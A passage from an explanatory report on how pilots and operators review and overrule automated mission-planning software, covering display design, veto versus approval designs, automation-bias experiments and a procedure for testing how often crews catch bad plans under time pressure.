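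The study was exploratory, and its six participants discussed still pictures of a radar screen with no time limit, so it can't show how often a controller, or a pilot with a veto button, would act at the wrong moment. The task was also more open-ended than rejecting one plan. But the result is more troubling because the group failed to find a good intervention even with unlimited time.

The 9-second example has the same problem. A pilot who vetoes the plan at second 3 has barely started to read it, while one who vetoes at second 8 has read it properly but has only 1 second to find something better and will probably do nothing. That is why the loss comparison counts every rejection as a loss of N. A veto would be much more useful if the computer kept a second plan ready that the pilot could switch to with one press.

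An alarm that tells the person when to step in doesn't solve the problem. Dekker and Woods argue that designers typically set such alarms to go off too early or too late. An early alarm interrupts the person over conflicts that local knowledge would have explained away, and a late one leaves them with a situation that is already getting worse. The person then has to take over completely or leave the machine alone, with no way to assist it.

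Experience may not teach people when to intervene either. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody learns whether the intervention was necessary. After a few such cases the controller may start to wait longer, then return to intervening early after a near miss. A pilot who vetoes a turn and is not hit has the same difficulty, because the veto may have been right or the missile may have missed.

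Dekker and Woods recommended that the machine report its growing difficulty before it reaches its limits, and that it let the person ask what is wrong and make partial corrections. The controllers in their study had found it easier to tell aircraft in general where not to go than to direct each one. In the drone scene, while the formation is still on its old route, the planner could show that only two safe detours remain, and then only one. A pilot who has watched the options disappear will understand the final plan much sooner than one who first sees it when the countdown starts.

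## Designing what the pilot sees before deciding

A pilot who first sees a plan when the countdown starts has to understand the situation and judge the plan in the same few seconds. A good display can speed up both tasks, but a poor one can lead pilots to make worse choices than they would with a plain map, even if they like it.

### One plan or several

The simplest display shows one recommended plan. *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of such a display at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots flew a simulator from target to target around circles of bad weather, using three map displays in turn. One showed only the helicopter, the targets and the weather. Another added the shortest safe route the software could find. The third showed where the pilot could safely turn and how much distance a turn would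 add, but suggested no route.

The software could plan only routes with a single turn. On some legs the best route needed two turns, because it ran through a gap between two weather areas. On others, a new weather area appeared on the map, but the software ignored it. Each pilot faced both situations with each display.

| Display | Chose the gap | Chose the shorter way round new weather | Total |
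|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| One suggested route | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Map with limits | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

Pilots with the suggested route did worse than those with only the plain map, even though they could see everything on that map, including the gap. Nobody followed the suggestion into bad weather, but when the suggested line crossed the new weather area, half the pilots kept to its direction and added a detour, although going around the other side was shorter. With so few pilots, only the result for the gap was statistically significant.

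The researchers chose these legs because the advice on them was poor, so 6 out of 16 is weak evidence about ordinary flying. If a suggestion is poor on 1 leg in 20 and makes pilots miss the best choice on half of those legs, they lose 2.5 good choices per 100 legs. The suggestion also helped pilots judge their fuel range. On the course without new weather, they overestimated how far their fuel would take them four times with the plain map and five times with the limits, but never with the suggested route. Designers should worry more that the pilots preferred the suggestion even when it was plainly wrong. Asking pilots which display they like won't reveal this problem.

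*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a study of 30 airline pilots who replanned routes with a computer's help. Some of them followed poor routes that the computer suggested. The researchers were concerned about "brittleness", the tendency of planning software to fail in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that showing pilots several plans to compare helps them decide. In the study, 32 airline pilots in four groups of eight chose diversion airports in an A320 simulation. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg, and the software recommended up to three airports with Hanover at the top. It did not account for other Hamburg traffic that would also divert to Hanover and fill it up. Six of the eight pilots whose only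 AI support was the recommendations chose Hanover without considering this traffic, compared with one of the eight who saw the same airport data without AI support.

The other airports on the list didn't help those six pilots, because the software had left out the same factor when ranking all of them. A longer list also takes more time to read. In another scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack, pilots tended to check only the first option.

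Alternative plans are more useful when they differ in something the pilot can judge. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a fighter-cockpit display for directing drones, developed at the German Aerospace Center with advice from fighter pilots. In its example, a missile system appears near an airfield that eight drones are due to attack. The screen shows the current plan beside two alternatives, and the map shows which drone would go to which target under each. One plan might be more likely to destroy the targets, while another would put fewer drones at risk. The pilot may well be better able than the software to judge how many drones are worth risking to attack the airfield.

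Each plan has a bar showing its expected success and, below that, bars showing its risk and how well it meets the mission's objectives. Icons under the bars turn from grey to yellow or red as problems grow, and the pilot can select an icon for details. This is a sensible way to fit a complicated plan on a small screen, but the team has not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots.

The success rate may not be a probability. In one example, a plan that meets 60 percent of its objectives and carries 80 percent risk has a 40 percent success rate. That rate matches the simple average of 60 percent and the 20 percent left after subtracting the risk from 100. If it was calculated this way, it is a score, and a pilot would be wrong to read it as a four-in-ten chance of success.

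A pilot with seconds to decide can probably use no more than one plan and one alternative. The alternative should rest on a different main assumption, such as which airspace is clear, because two versions of a northern route would both fail if the northern airspace were not clear.

### The plan alone or the limits around it

The third Delft display drew ellipses around the direct line from the helicopter to its target. Turning at any point on one ellipse adds the same distance to the trip. For a target at distance D, the ellipse for an extra distance e reaches this far to each side of the direct line:

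½ × √((D + e)² − D²)

If the target is 10 kilometres away, the 1-kilometre ellipse reaches 2.3 kilometres to each side, and the 4-kilometre ellipse reaches 4.9. A pilot can therefore see that a modest detour adds very little distance, which is hard to estimate from a plain map. The display also shaded the area where a turn would keep the helicopter clear of the weather.

Limits have an advantage when the software misses something. The new weather area made the suggested route useless and part of the shaded area wrong, but the ellipses stayed correct because they depend only on distance. A pilot could still use them to compare the two ways round.

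Even so, the pilots did not make more good choices with the limits than with the plain map. They found the display hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much". More training might have helped, but a pilot with 12 seconds to decide has no time to explore ellipses. That pilot could still use one or two limits that rule out routes, such as the edge of missile range or a closed block of airspace.

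Drawing those limits around a suggested route might make the pilot less inclined to accept it, because the pilot could see other ways through. The Delft team didn't test that combination, but it would be easy to test.

### Reasons and uncertainty

Designers often hope that explaining a recommendation will help people judge it. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested explanations with a NASA flight-planning aid. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground-based dispatchers and diverted six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. The software recommended a runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it also gave the chance of landing at the first attempt, and in others it gave that chance and the reasons behind it.

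Explanations raised the pilots' trust and reduced their checking. Pilots looked up the weather or approach charts behind 62 to 65 percent of recommendations that came without an explanation, and 28 to 44 percent of those that came with one. According to the paper's abstract, pilots agreed more with the software when it explained more, but the effect on agreement in the results section was not statistically significant.

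More agreement would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the experiment included no deliberately wrong recommendations. Every recommendation was the option the software rated best, even for the half of the aircraft that had only risky options. Checking less saves time when the advice is right but makes errors easier to miss when it is wrong, and the study can't show whether explanations help people catch those errors.

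It does show that a number can direct a busy person's attention. Without the landing chance, pilots looked for other options for about 74 percent of aircraft, whether the risk was high or low. When they could see the chance, they looked for other options for 76 to 78 percent of the high-risk aircraft but only 37 to 38 percent of the low-risk ones. Adding written reasons made no significant difference to how much they checked. A display for urgent decisions should therefore include a short sign of uncertainty, but probably not a paragraph of reasons.

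Such a sign helps only if it is accurate. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 28 people, half of them military pilots, directed four drones from an F-16 simulator to find and destroy air-defence radars. A tablet showed the software's confidence score for each contact being a real target rather than a decoy, and a score above 80 percent counted as a recommendation to attack. Some of the scores were misleading, but participants could check them by opening each drone's own sensor readings.

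In missions with mostly bad scores, participants followed fewer recommendations and rated their trust at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.8 in missions with mostly good scores. They also identified fewer contacts correctly, so becoming suspicious didn't fully protect them. After each decision, a message told them whether the contact had been real, which is help a combat pilot may not get.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early recommendations set the level of trust, which changed little when the recommendations' accuracy changed mid-mission. This would be an important warning if confirmed, but the paper's mission schedule and results section are inconsistent about which mission started with good advice, so someone should repeat the test.

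A percentage is also hard for a pilot to question. "One sensor of three" is less precise than "83 percent", but the pilot can see from it what the confidence is based on and where to look for more evidence.

Colour can work as a hidden recommendation. In the Hamburg scenario, the software recommended no airport to one group of pilots and only highlighted possible problems. It marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, although pilots considered the wetness harmless, and several found the red hard to ignore. Four of the eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. Designers should reserve red for problems that rule a plan out, and check with pilots which problems those are.

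### Support before the decision

Many designs leave the question of trust to the end, when the pilot has to decide whether to believe a recommendation, an explanation and perhaps a confidence score. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues showed two mock-ups of a diversion aid to eight experienced pilots and found that they didn't want to make that judgement. Seven said they would use such a system only if they could rely on it. One said that a system that might be missing something "occupies me more than making the decision myself".

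Six of the same eight pilots said they would double-check its advice. The group wanted to do much of the thinking earlier. Pilots already keep a backup airport in mind throughout a flight, and five welcomed a display that would help them do so by pointing out problems at nearby airports before anything went wrong.

These are opinions about mock-ups, and pilots can like a display that misleads them, as the Delft pilots did. But the 2024 experiment tested the idea by letting one group use the airport display throughout the flight and also giving them recommendations in an emergency. In the heart-attack scenario, this group decided 82 seconds faster on average than the group that saw only recommendations. Many had already chosen Casablanca for urgent cases, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

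The evidence for the displays is promising but weak. In the Hamburg scenario, three of the eight pilots with the displays chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with six of the eight who had only recommendations. If the displays made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about one time in six. The time saving was also not statistically significant by the usual standard.

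Preparation can also go out of date. In a third scenario, pilots spent several minutes dealing with a failed engine, and by the time they turned to choosing an airport, the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess their position. A combat display would have to keep its escape routes current without distracting the pilot each time they changed. In the drone scene, it could show a faint route to either side from the start of each leg, so that the pilot already had an opinion about going north or south when the radar appeared.

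### Accept, reject, edit or ignore

Accept-or-reject interfaces may offer pilots too few choices. German researchers built a planning assistant for a two-seat military helicopter whose commander also directs three small drones. The assistant is designed to step in as little and as late as possible. When it finds a problem, it sends a short message with a proposed solution and draws the solution on the map. The commander can accept the proposal, reject it or ignore it.

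Four crews flew five simulated missions each. When a new threat appeared on the route, commanders accepted 13 of 18 proposals. In the other five cases, they switched to an alternative route they already had three times and replanned by hand twice. When the mission itself changed, the assistant proposed a new route and new drone tasks together, and commanders accepted about 90 percent of these proposals. During planning on the ground, when they had time to think, they rejected or ignored every proposal.

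If pilots can ignore a proposal, those already working on the problem don't have to stop and dismiss a message. This is safe only in an approval design, because in a veto design ignoring a plan means accepting it. The high acceptance rates are hard to interpret because the pilots also said that several proposals were difficult to understand, so they may have accepted some plans without fully understanding them.

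Postponing a decision makes sense only if the person can see how long the plan will stay workable. *Designing an Interactive Local and Global Decision Support System* (Ryan, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes a planner for the deck of an aircraft carrier that solves this problem. If an aircraft is leaking fuel, a red line on the timeline marks the last moment at which the software can still find a workable schedule. The operator has until then to ask for a new one.

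Before requesting a new schedule, the operator can rank groups such as airborne aircraft and deck crew, and drag an aircraft's tasks earlier or later. The software then shows its proposed schedule below the current one. A diamond with four coloured triangles shows which groups would gain and which would lose. Nothing changes until the operator presses "Accept". Showing both schedules lets the operator ask why a catapult has dropped out of the new one, rather than only check that the new one looks reasonable.

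That error occurred in simulated trials with a failed catapult, where the planner treated other catapults as permanently out of action whenever a crew member briefly stood too close. Rules of thumb from naval experts gave shorter missions and fewer near-collisions than the planner did. The planner did better in a harder case, in which two damaged aircraft needed to land. These trials compared ways of making schedules, and the team hadn't yet run a full usability study, so the results don't show whether operators would notice the missing catapult.

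Editing lets a person keep the good part of a plan, but it can also produce false confirmation. Some pilots in the diversion experiment relaxed the software's criteria until it recommended the airport they already favoured, then took the recommendation as confirmation, though it now only reflected their own opinion. One pilot couldn't make the favoured airport rank first and reconsidered, which was probably the most useful edit in the study.

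Because the pilot has only seconds, each edit has to be a single press that selects a change the designers prepared in advance, such as "other side" or "no jamming".

### When time runs out

None of these experiments compared different defaults for when a pilot doesn't answer, so the designer has to choose one by reasoning. The old plan can stay in force, the new plan can start, or the machine can carry out a smaller part of the new plan. The expected-loss comparison can help the designer choose for each type of action, but the display must then make the default obvious. A shrinking bar by itself could mean "act before this disappears" or "stop this before it happens", and a pilot who guesses wrong may do nothing when a response is needed.

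If the pilot doesn't answer, carrying out part of the plan is often the best compromise. In the drone scene, the formation could make the turn, which the pilot can reverse, but hold off on jamming. The software has to work out this fallback as a separate plan and check that it is safe, rather than just delete the jamming from the full plan. If the northern route is safe only while a drone jams the radar, taking it without jamming may be worse than carrying out none of the plan.

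The accept button also needs an expiry time. If a turn must begin by second 6 and the autopilot takes 0.3 seconds to start it, the button should stop working at second 5.7. Otherwise the pilot could press it too late for the turn to keep the aircraft outside missile range.

When a planner updates several times a second, a pilot may read one route and accept its replacement. The screen should keep a plan unchanged once the pilot has seen it. If new data makes that plan unsafe, the software should withdraw it with a distinct sound and mark the new one as new.

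The same action should have the same outcome on every flight. A pilot who spent last week with a system that waits for approval will expect it to wait this week too.

### A screen for a six-second decision

This last example is invented and untested. Suppose the radar in the drone scene appears closer, so the pilot has only 6 seconds from when the plan appears to the last moment a turn would work. In the earlier time budget, the pilot needed 7 seconds, including 2 to notice the prompt and 3 to read the plan. Showing the prompt in the helmet display with its own sound might cut the time to notice it to 1 second. If the pilot can also read the plan in 2 seconds, the total falls to 5 seconds, which leaves 1 to spare.

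At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 2 seconds is enough for eight words. The screen therefore has to rely on symbols that the pilot already knows:

| What the pilot sees | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| A ring showing missile range, dashed if only one sensor has identified the radar | It shows the limit that matters most and how far to trust it, without a percentage |
| Two routes around the ring, equally bright, labelled "NORTH" and "SOUTH +20 S" | A single line could hide the other way round, and the pilot can weigh 20 seconds |
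| "TRAFFIC 4 MIN OLD" beside the northern route | This is the assumption that the pilot is most likely to know is wrong |
| A countdown that shrinks along one of the routes | It shows both the time left and where the formation will go if the pilot doesn't answer |
| A thumb switch: left for north, right for south, press to stay on course | The pilot can choose something better in one movement, where a reject button would leave nothing |

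The screen leaves out the success score, the reasons, the fuel state and the tasks of individual drones, because the pilot can't use them in 2 seconds. It also leaves out jamming, because the pilot decided on that before take-off, and the drones stay silent unless the pilot orders otherwise. Both routes have been faintly visible since the start of the leg, so only the ring, the labels and the countdown are new.

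Suppose the shorter northern route is the default. A pilot who heard the controller's call about friendly aircraft sees that the traffic data is 4 minutes old, remembers that the call came a minute ago, and pushes the switch to the right. Another pilot, still talking on the radio, doesn't answer, and the formation turns north towards the friendly aircraft. A third looks at the screen and misses the warning, much as airline pilots in another experiment missed conflicts in the plans they were checking.

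The label can't help the second pilot, but the software can use the age of its traffic data to choose the default route. If the data is old to the north and fresh to the south, the software can make the southern route the default, even though it adds 20 seconds.

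## Testing whether people reject bad plans under time pressure

Those airline pilots took part in the most direct test of an approval design. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents each while air traffic control sent them new instructions. Every descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction was unsuitable, or the flight computer was about to carry it out incorrectly. A pilot who noticed the conflict could refuse or step in, but the pilots often didn't notice, especially when they were short of time, and the computer went ahead.

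### Which conflicts the pilots missed

In an earlier paper on the same research, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, Olson and Sarter (1999) distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over how to implement it. The drone-scene versions in the table are invented.

| Conflict | What is wrong | A version from the drone scene |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: inappropriate | The instruction breaks another rule or flight constraint | The route enters airspace that the pilot has orders to avoid |
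| Goal: impossible | The instruction doesn't fit the aircraft's present state, such as a "descent" to a higher altitude | The turn begins at a point the formation has already passed |
| Implementation: too little | The automation does less than the pilot expects | Three drones get new tasks and the fourth keeps its old one |
| Implementation: too much | The automation does more than the pilot expects | Accepting the turn also starts the jamming |
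| Implementation: different | The automation does the task in an unexpected or unwanted way | The formation turns north but climbs into the radar's view |

Pilots did worse on implementation conflicts than on goal conflicts, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot who agrees to a turn watches for the turn and has no reason to watch for jamming. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. An accept-or-reject screen should therefore show every action that one press will start, including any that the engineers consider minor side effects.

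The experiment also compared text displays with graphic ones. The abstract of the dissertation behind the research, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999), lists three factors besides conflict type that made detection worse, namely time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation. Display format isn't on the list. The effect of low trust is surprising, since a suspicious pilot ought to check more. One possible explanation is that pilots who distrust a system use it less and so know less about what it normally does.

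Some pilots had a system that loaded each instruction into the flight computer automatically. Olson reports that these pilots knew less about their aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft climbed instead, some reacted late or tried to diagnose an autopilot fault that didn't exist. Typing in the instructed altitude may have made other pilots compare it with their current one.

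Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Effects of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, also sent pilots unacceptable instructions and measured whether they noticed, but their results suggested that automatic loading might be better than manual entry. Typing a number can make a pilot think about it, but it also takes attention away from everything else, so a designer can't assume that removing typing will help or hurt. A 12-second decision leaves no time for typing, so the screen has to prompt the comparison in another way, for example by drawing the new altitude next to the current one.

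### Turning to the software when orders change

Unlike Olson and Sarter's pilots, who had to judge whatever the machine proposed, participants in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could choose whether to use the software. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, asked them to match Tomahawk missiles to missions, either by hand or with software that produced a complete set of matches. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Participants also had to favour important missions, reliable missiles and ships that were soon due back in port.

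The team analysed data from 16 participants, who each planned two strikes with five minutes for each. In one, new orders arrived with 90 seconds left and reversed the missions' order of priority. The odds of calling on the software were twice as high in this scenario as in the other (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For example, if half the participants would otherwise have called on the software, doubling the odds would raise that share to two thirds.

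Overall performance didn't fall significantly under pressure. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the software may have made up for the lost time, or that the pressure may not have been severe enough to harm performance. With 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate fall. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software when the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

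The participant who scored best under pressure trusted the software and thought its plans were good enough. After the new orders arrived, this participant had the software make a plan and then reassigned one pair of missiles. Others refused to use the software because they knew its plans weren't optimal. The experimenters had the impression that people who tried to find the best possible plan by hand suffered most from the change.

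Trusting the software was a good strategy in this experiment because its plans, though usually imperfect, never broke the rules on warheads and navigation. Nobody had to catch a dangerous plan, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would catch one. It does support letting people edit a plan.

### Checking the evidence and still missing the error

People can also look at the right evidence and fail to see that it contradicts the machine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which valves leaked and sensors failed. The students had to find each fault and order the right repair while doing two smaller tasks. They worked in four groups of 14:

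- One group had no help.
- One had an aid that diagnosed the fault.
- One had an aid that also listed the actions to take.
- One had an approval design, in which the aid diagnosed the fault and carried out the whole response if the student confirmed.

The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses. Its first 18 diagnoses were right. The 19th was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. In the group with no help, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so the task wasn't too hard.

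When the diagnosis was wrong, 43 percent of people followed it with the diagnosis alone, 50 percent with the list of actions and 36 percent with the approval design. These differences could easily be due to chance. With 14 people in a group, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have detected only a very large difference between the aids.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down when the readings disagreed with the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues compare the behavior of the 11 to looking without seeing. A log of which pages a pilot opened is therefore weak evidence that the pilot checked the plan, and time spent on each item seems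 a better thing to record.

The aids were still useful. Aided students diagnosed nearly 100 percent of the other faults correctly, compared with about 91 percent for students working alone over the same period. Students with the approval design also found faults fastest, in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the other aids. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis then found the right one, aided students would be right 57 percent of the time when the aid was wrong and about 100 percent when it was right. On those figures, the aid would improve accuracy if it was wrong less than about 21 percent of the time. People would probably trust an aid less if it failed that often, so the true break-even point may differ.

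Other experiments that Manzey and colleagues review found that wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended a response. In one, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots an aid that either only identified ice on the wings or tail or also recommended a response. Both versions helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater when the aid had recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in command and control decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when it was a specific recommendation.

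Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person objected (a veto design). People with the veto design spent more time cross-checking the aid's diagnoses. They may have done so because they knew the machine would act without them. But the veto design also gave them a fixed interval to object, so they may have used the time because it was available. The result is too ambiguous to show which design has the higher catch rate.

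### Military cadets and wrong advice

Most of this research predates current AI and was done with civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment on military decisions, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with help from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias was strongest among people with a little knowledge of AI and levelled off among those who knew the most.

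In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The AI was only a description on the screen, so the experiment tested how people respond to AI advice, not how well any current system works.

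In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. With five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets should produce about 524 such trials, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. Among trials with wrong advice, the rates would be about 8 and 18 percent, close to the 8.3 and 18.2 percent that their statistical model predicts after allowing for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

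The reported figures for rejecting correct advice, 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians, shouldn't be used as false rejection rates. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so a cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI supported, seems to count as rejecting correct advice. If such cases were not included, the figure would mean that cadets refused nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions.

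The same problem affects the wrong-advice trials, because some people will have already chosen the wrong answer that the advice then supported. They couldn't switch to an answer they already held, so they don't count as biased, but they didn't catch the error either. The comparison between cadets and civilians is more informative than the percentages.

Even that comparison has weaknesses. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries. The cadets scored 77 percent in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. Of the cadets invited, 45 percent completed the survey. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't adjust for everything that distinguishes a West Point volunteer from other young people. Kahn and colleagues think training is the likely explanation but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

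Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it said the adviser was still in testing (4.6 percent). The advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the cadets were responding to a label that carried no information. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, but it would be only if the description were accurate. A crew could respond the same way to a manufacturer's assurance.

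Unlike users of an accept-or-reject interface, participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. A pilot with 12 seconds to decide sees the machine's plan first and may never form an independent view. A design team has to run its own test to find out how often pilots in this position would reject a bad plan.

### A test procedure

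The test should use the real screen and planner, in a simulator that also makes the pilot fly, navigate and answer the radio.

1. Run the planner by itself through many realistic situations, and have experts judge its plans with no time limit. This gives an estimate of how often it produces a bad plan, and a stock of real bad plans to use in the test. Faults that an engineer invents may be too obvious, since current AI errors are often plausible.
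2. Sort the bad plans by type, using Olson and Sarter's categories, and by whether the screen or radio gives the pilot enough evidence to detect the fault. Include some plans that do more than the pilot would expect.
3. Give some pilots the same situations with no plan, and others the plans with no time limit. If pilots with unlimited time miss a fault, more seconds in the cockpit won't help.
4. Mix the bad plans with good ones in an unpredictable order, and tell the pilots only what they would know about the planner's reliability in service.
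5. Vary the time allowed, for example 6, 12 and 30 seconds, and change the order between pilots so that practice doesn't favour one of them.
6. Record whether the pilot accepted, rejected, edited or didn't answer, how long it took and which items the pilot looked at. Afterwards, ask why.

Pilots need enough practice before the test starts. In the missile-planning experiment, people did better in whichever scenario came second, which suggests that they were still learning the interface when the measurements began. If two people will share the approval in service, they should take the test together. Olson cites research in which a second crew member caught relatively few errors because both people understood the situation similarly, so multiplying two individual miss rates would greatly underestimate how often the pair misses an error.

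The results should record late replies separately. Suppose pilots see 100 bad plans, reject 50, accept 30 and fail to answer the other 20 in time. Their catch rate among the plans they answered is 50 out of 80, or 62.5 percent. An approval design would stop 70 of the 100 plans because unanswered plans lapse, while a veto design would stop only 50 because unanswered plans go ahead. A team that counts lapsed plans as rejections will report a catch rate of 70 percent, which includes 20 plans whose errors the pilots may never have noticed.

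The catch rate also means little without the false rejection rate, since a pilot who rejects everything catches every bad plan. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity:

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A catch rate of 60 percent with 5 percent false rejections gives a sensitivity of 1.9. Suppose cutting the time from 12 seconds to 6 lowers the catch rate to 40 percent. If false rejections stay at 5 percent, sensitivity falls to 1.4, and the pilots have become worse at telling bad plans from good ones. They need more time or a clearer display. If false rejections fall to 1.6 percent, sensitivity is still 1.9. The pilots can tell the plans apart as well as before but are more willing to accept them, which the team may be able to change through training or instructions.

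### How many bad plans the test needs

A test that waits for the planner to make its own mistakes will take far too long. To estimate a catch rate c to within a margin m, with 95 percent confidence, the number of bad plans needed is about

n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ m²

The team doesn't know c in advance, so it should assume the worst case, which is 50 percent. For a margin of 10 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. If 3 percent of the planner's output is bad, pilots would have to judge 3,200 plans before 96 bad ones turned up. At two minutes for each decision and the flying that leads up to it, that is more than 100 hours in the simulator. Planting bad plans shortens the test:

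| Share of plans that are bad | Plans needed to include 96 bad ones | Simulator time at 2 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,200 | 107 hours |
| 5% | 1,920 | 64 hours |
| 10% | 960 | 32 hours |
| 20% | 480 | 16 hours |
| 50% | 192 | 6 hours |

A test in which half the plans are bad is the shortest but least realistic, because a pilot who meets a bad plan every other time will stop trusting the planner and check everything. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The test will therefore tend to overstate how many errors pilots would catch in service. It would be safer to make 5 or 10 percent of the plans bad and accept a longer test, or to test one group at 5 percent and another at 20 percent and compare the results.

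Manzey and colleagues' design also avoids the problem. They gave each person a long run of correct advice and then a single error, so everyone had learned to trust the aid by the time it made a mistake. But with this design each participant would judge only one bad plan, so the team would need 96 participants.

Using fewer pilots and giving each of them several bad plans is cheaper, but the answers are not independent, because a careful pilot will tend to catch far more of the errors than a careless one. Suppose 12 pilots each judge 8 bad plans, and the correlation between answers from the same pilot is 0.2. The standard correction divides the total of 96 answers by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.4, so they give only as much precision as 40 independent answers. The margin of error grows from 10 percentage points to about 15. To get back to 10, the team would need about 29 pilots, each judging 8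 plans.

Olson and Sarter's experiment, with 30 pilots and eight conflicts each, was about that size. By this calculation, it was large enough to estimate the overall detection rate to within 10 points, but not to estimate the rate for each type of conflict or level of time pressure as precisely. Comparing two time limits takes even more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 40 percent, the team needs about 95 independent answers to bad plans under each limit. For a fall from 60 to 50 percent, it needs about 385.

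The rejection rate for good plans is much easier to estimate precisely. In a test with 480 plans, 384 of them good, a 5 percent rejection rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points before any correction for repeated answers.

In the expected-loss comparison, p has to be the planner's own error rate from the first step, not the share of bad plans among those the pilots saw, because the team chose that share when it planted them. Using the planted share will make approval look better than it is.

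### What students and airline pilots can tell a designer

Experiments on students can show how people make mistakes. The experimenters had trained the students for several hours, and there is no special reason to expect that pilots would be different from those who opened the right readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. But the 43 percent who followed it can't serve as an estimate for combat crews, because crews have more practice and more to lose, and may also be tired or afraid.

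Students may also use planning software differently from military officers. Boussemart and colleagues thought their participants, mostly from MIT, tended to be technically minded and fond of detail, which may be why some rejected plans that were only good enough. One participant, an experienced US Air Force officer used to planning flights with a computer, accepted such plans readily. In a test that included dangerous plans, accepting plans readily might have been the worse habit.

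Airline pilots are closer to the people who will use the system, because they work with real automation every day and know how it can surprise them. Olson, who was an Air Force major, argued that the same problems would arise in any highly automated military system. That is a reasonable inference about the types of error, since fighter pilots also look for what they expect to see. It is a weaker inference about error rates, because airline crews can usually ask the controller to repeat an instruction, and nobody is designing false instructions to deceive them.

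Experience within a group also matters. In the 1999 simulator research, the pilots least likely to notice the automation's errors had between 600 and 1,500 hours in the aircraft. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training but didn't yet have enough experience to make up for it. A manufacturer that tests its interface only on senior test pilots could miss these less experienced pilots, although they may make up a large part of an operational squadron.

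The West Point cadets are future officers but not yet combat crews. They completed a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though it shows what such training might achieve. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers later in their careers and members of other services.

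A sensible programme would start with students or off-duty pilots to eliminate displays that fail badly, then measure how often operational crews catch bad plans, perhaps at an event like the DASH experiments. Each major version of the system would need new crews. Manzey and colleagues found in their second experiment that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does, so pilots who have just learned that the planner can send them the wrong way will check its next version more carefully than a squadron that has only seen it work.

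## Preparing air-defence crews to overrule the machine

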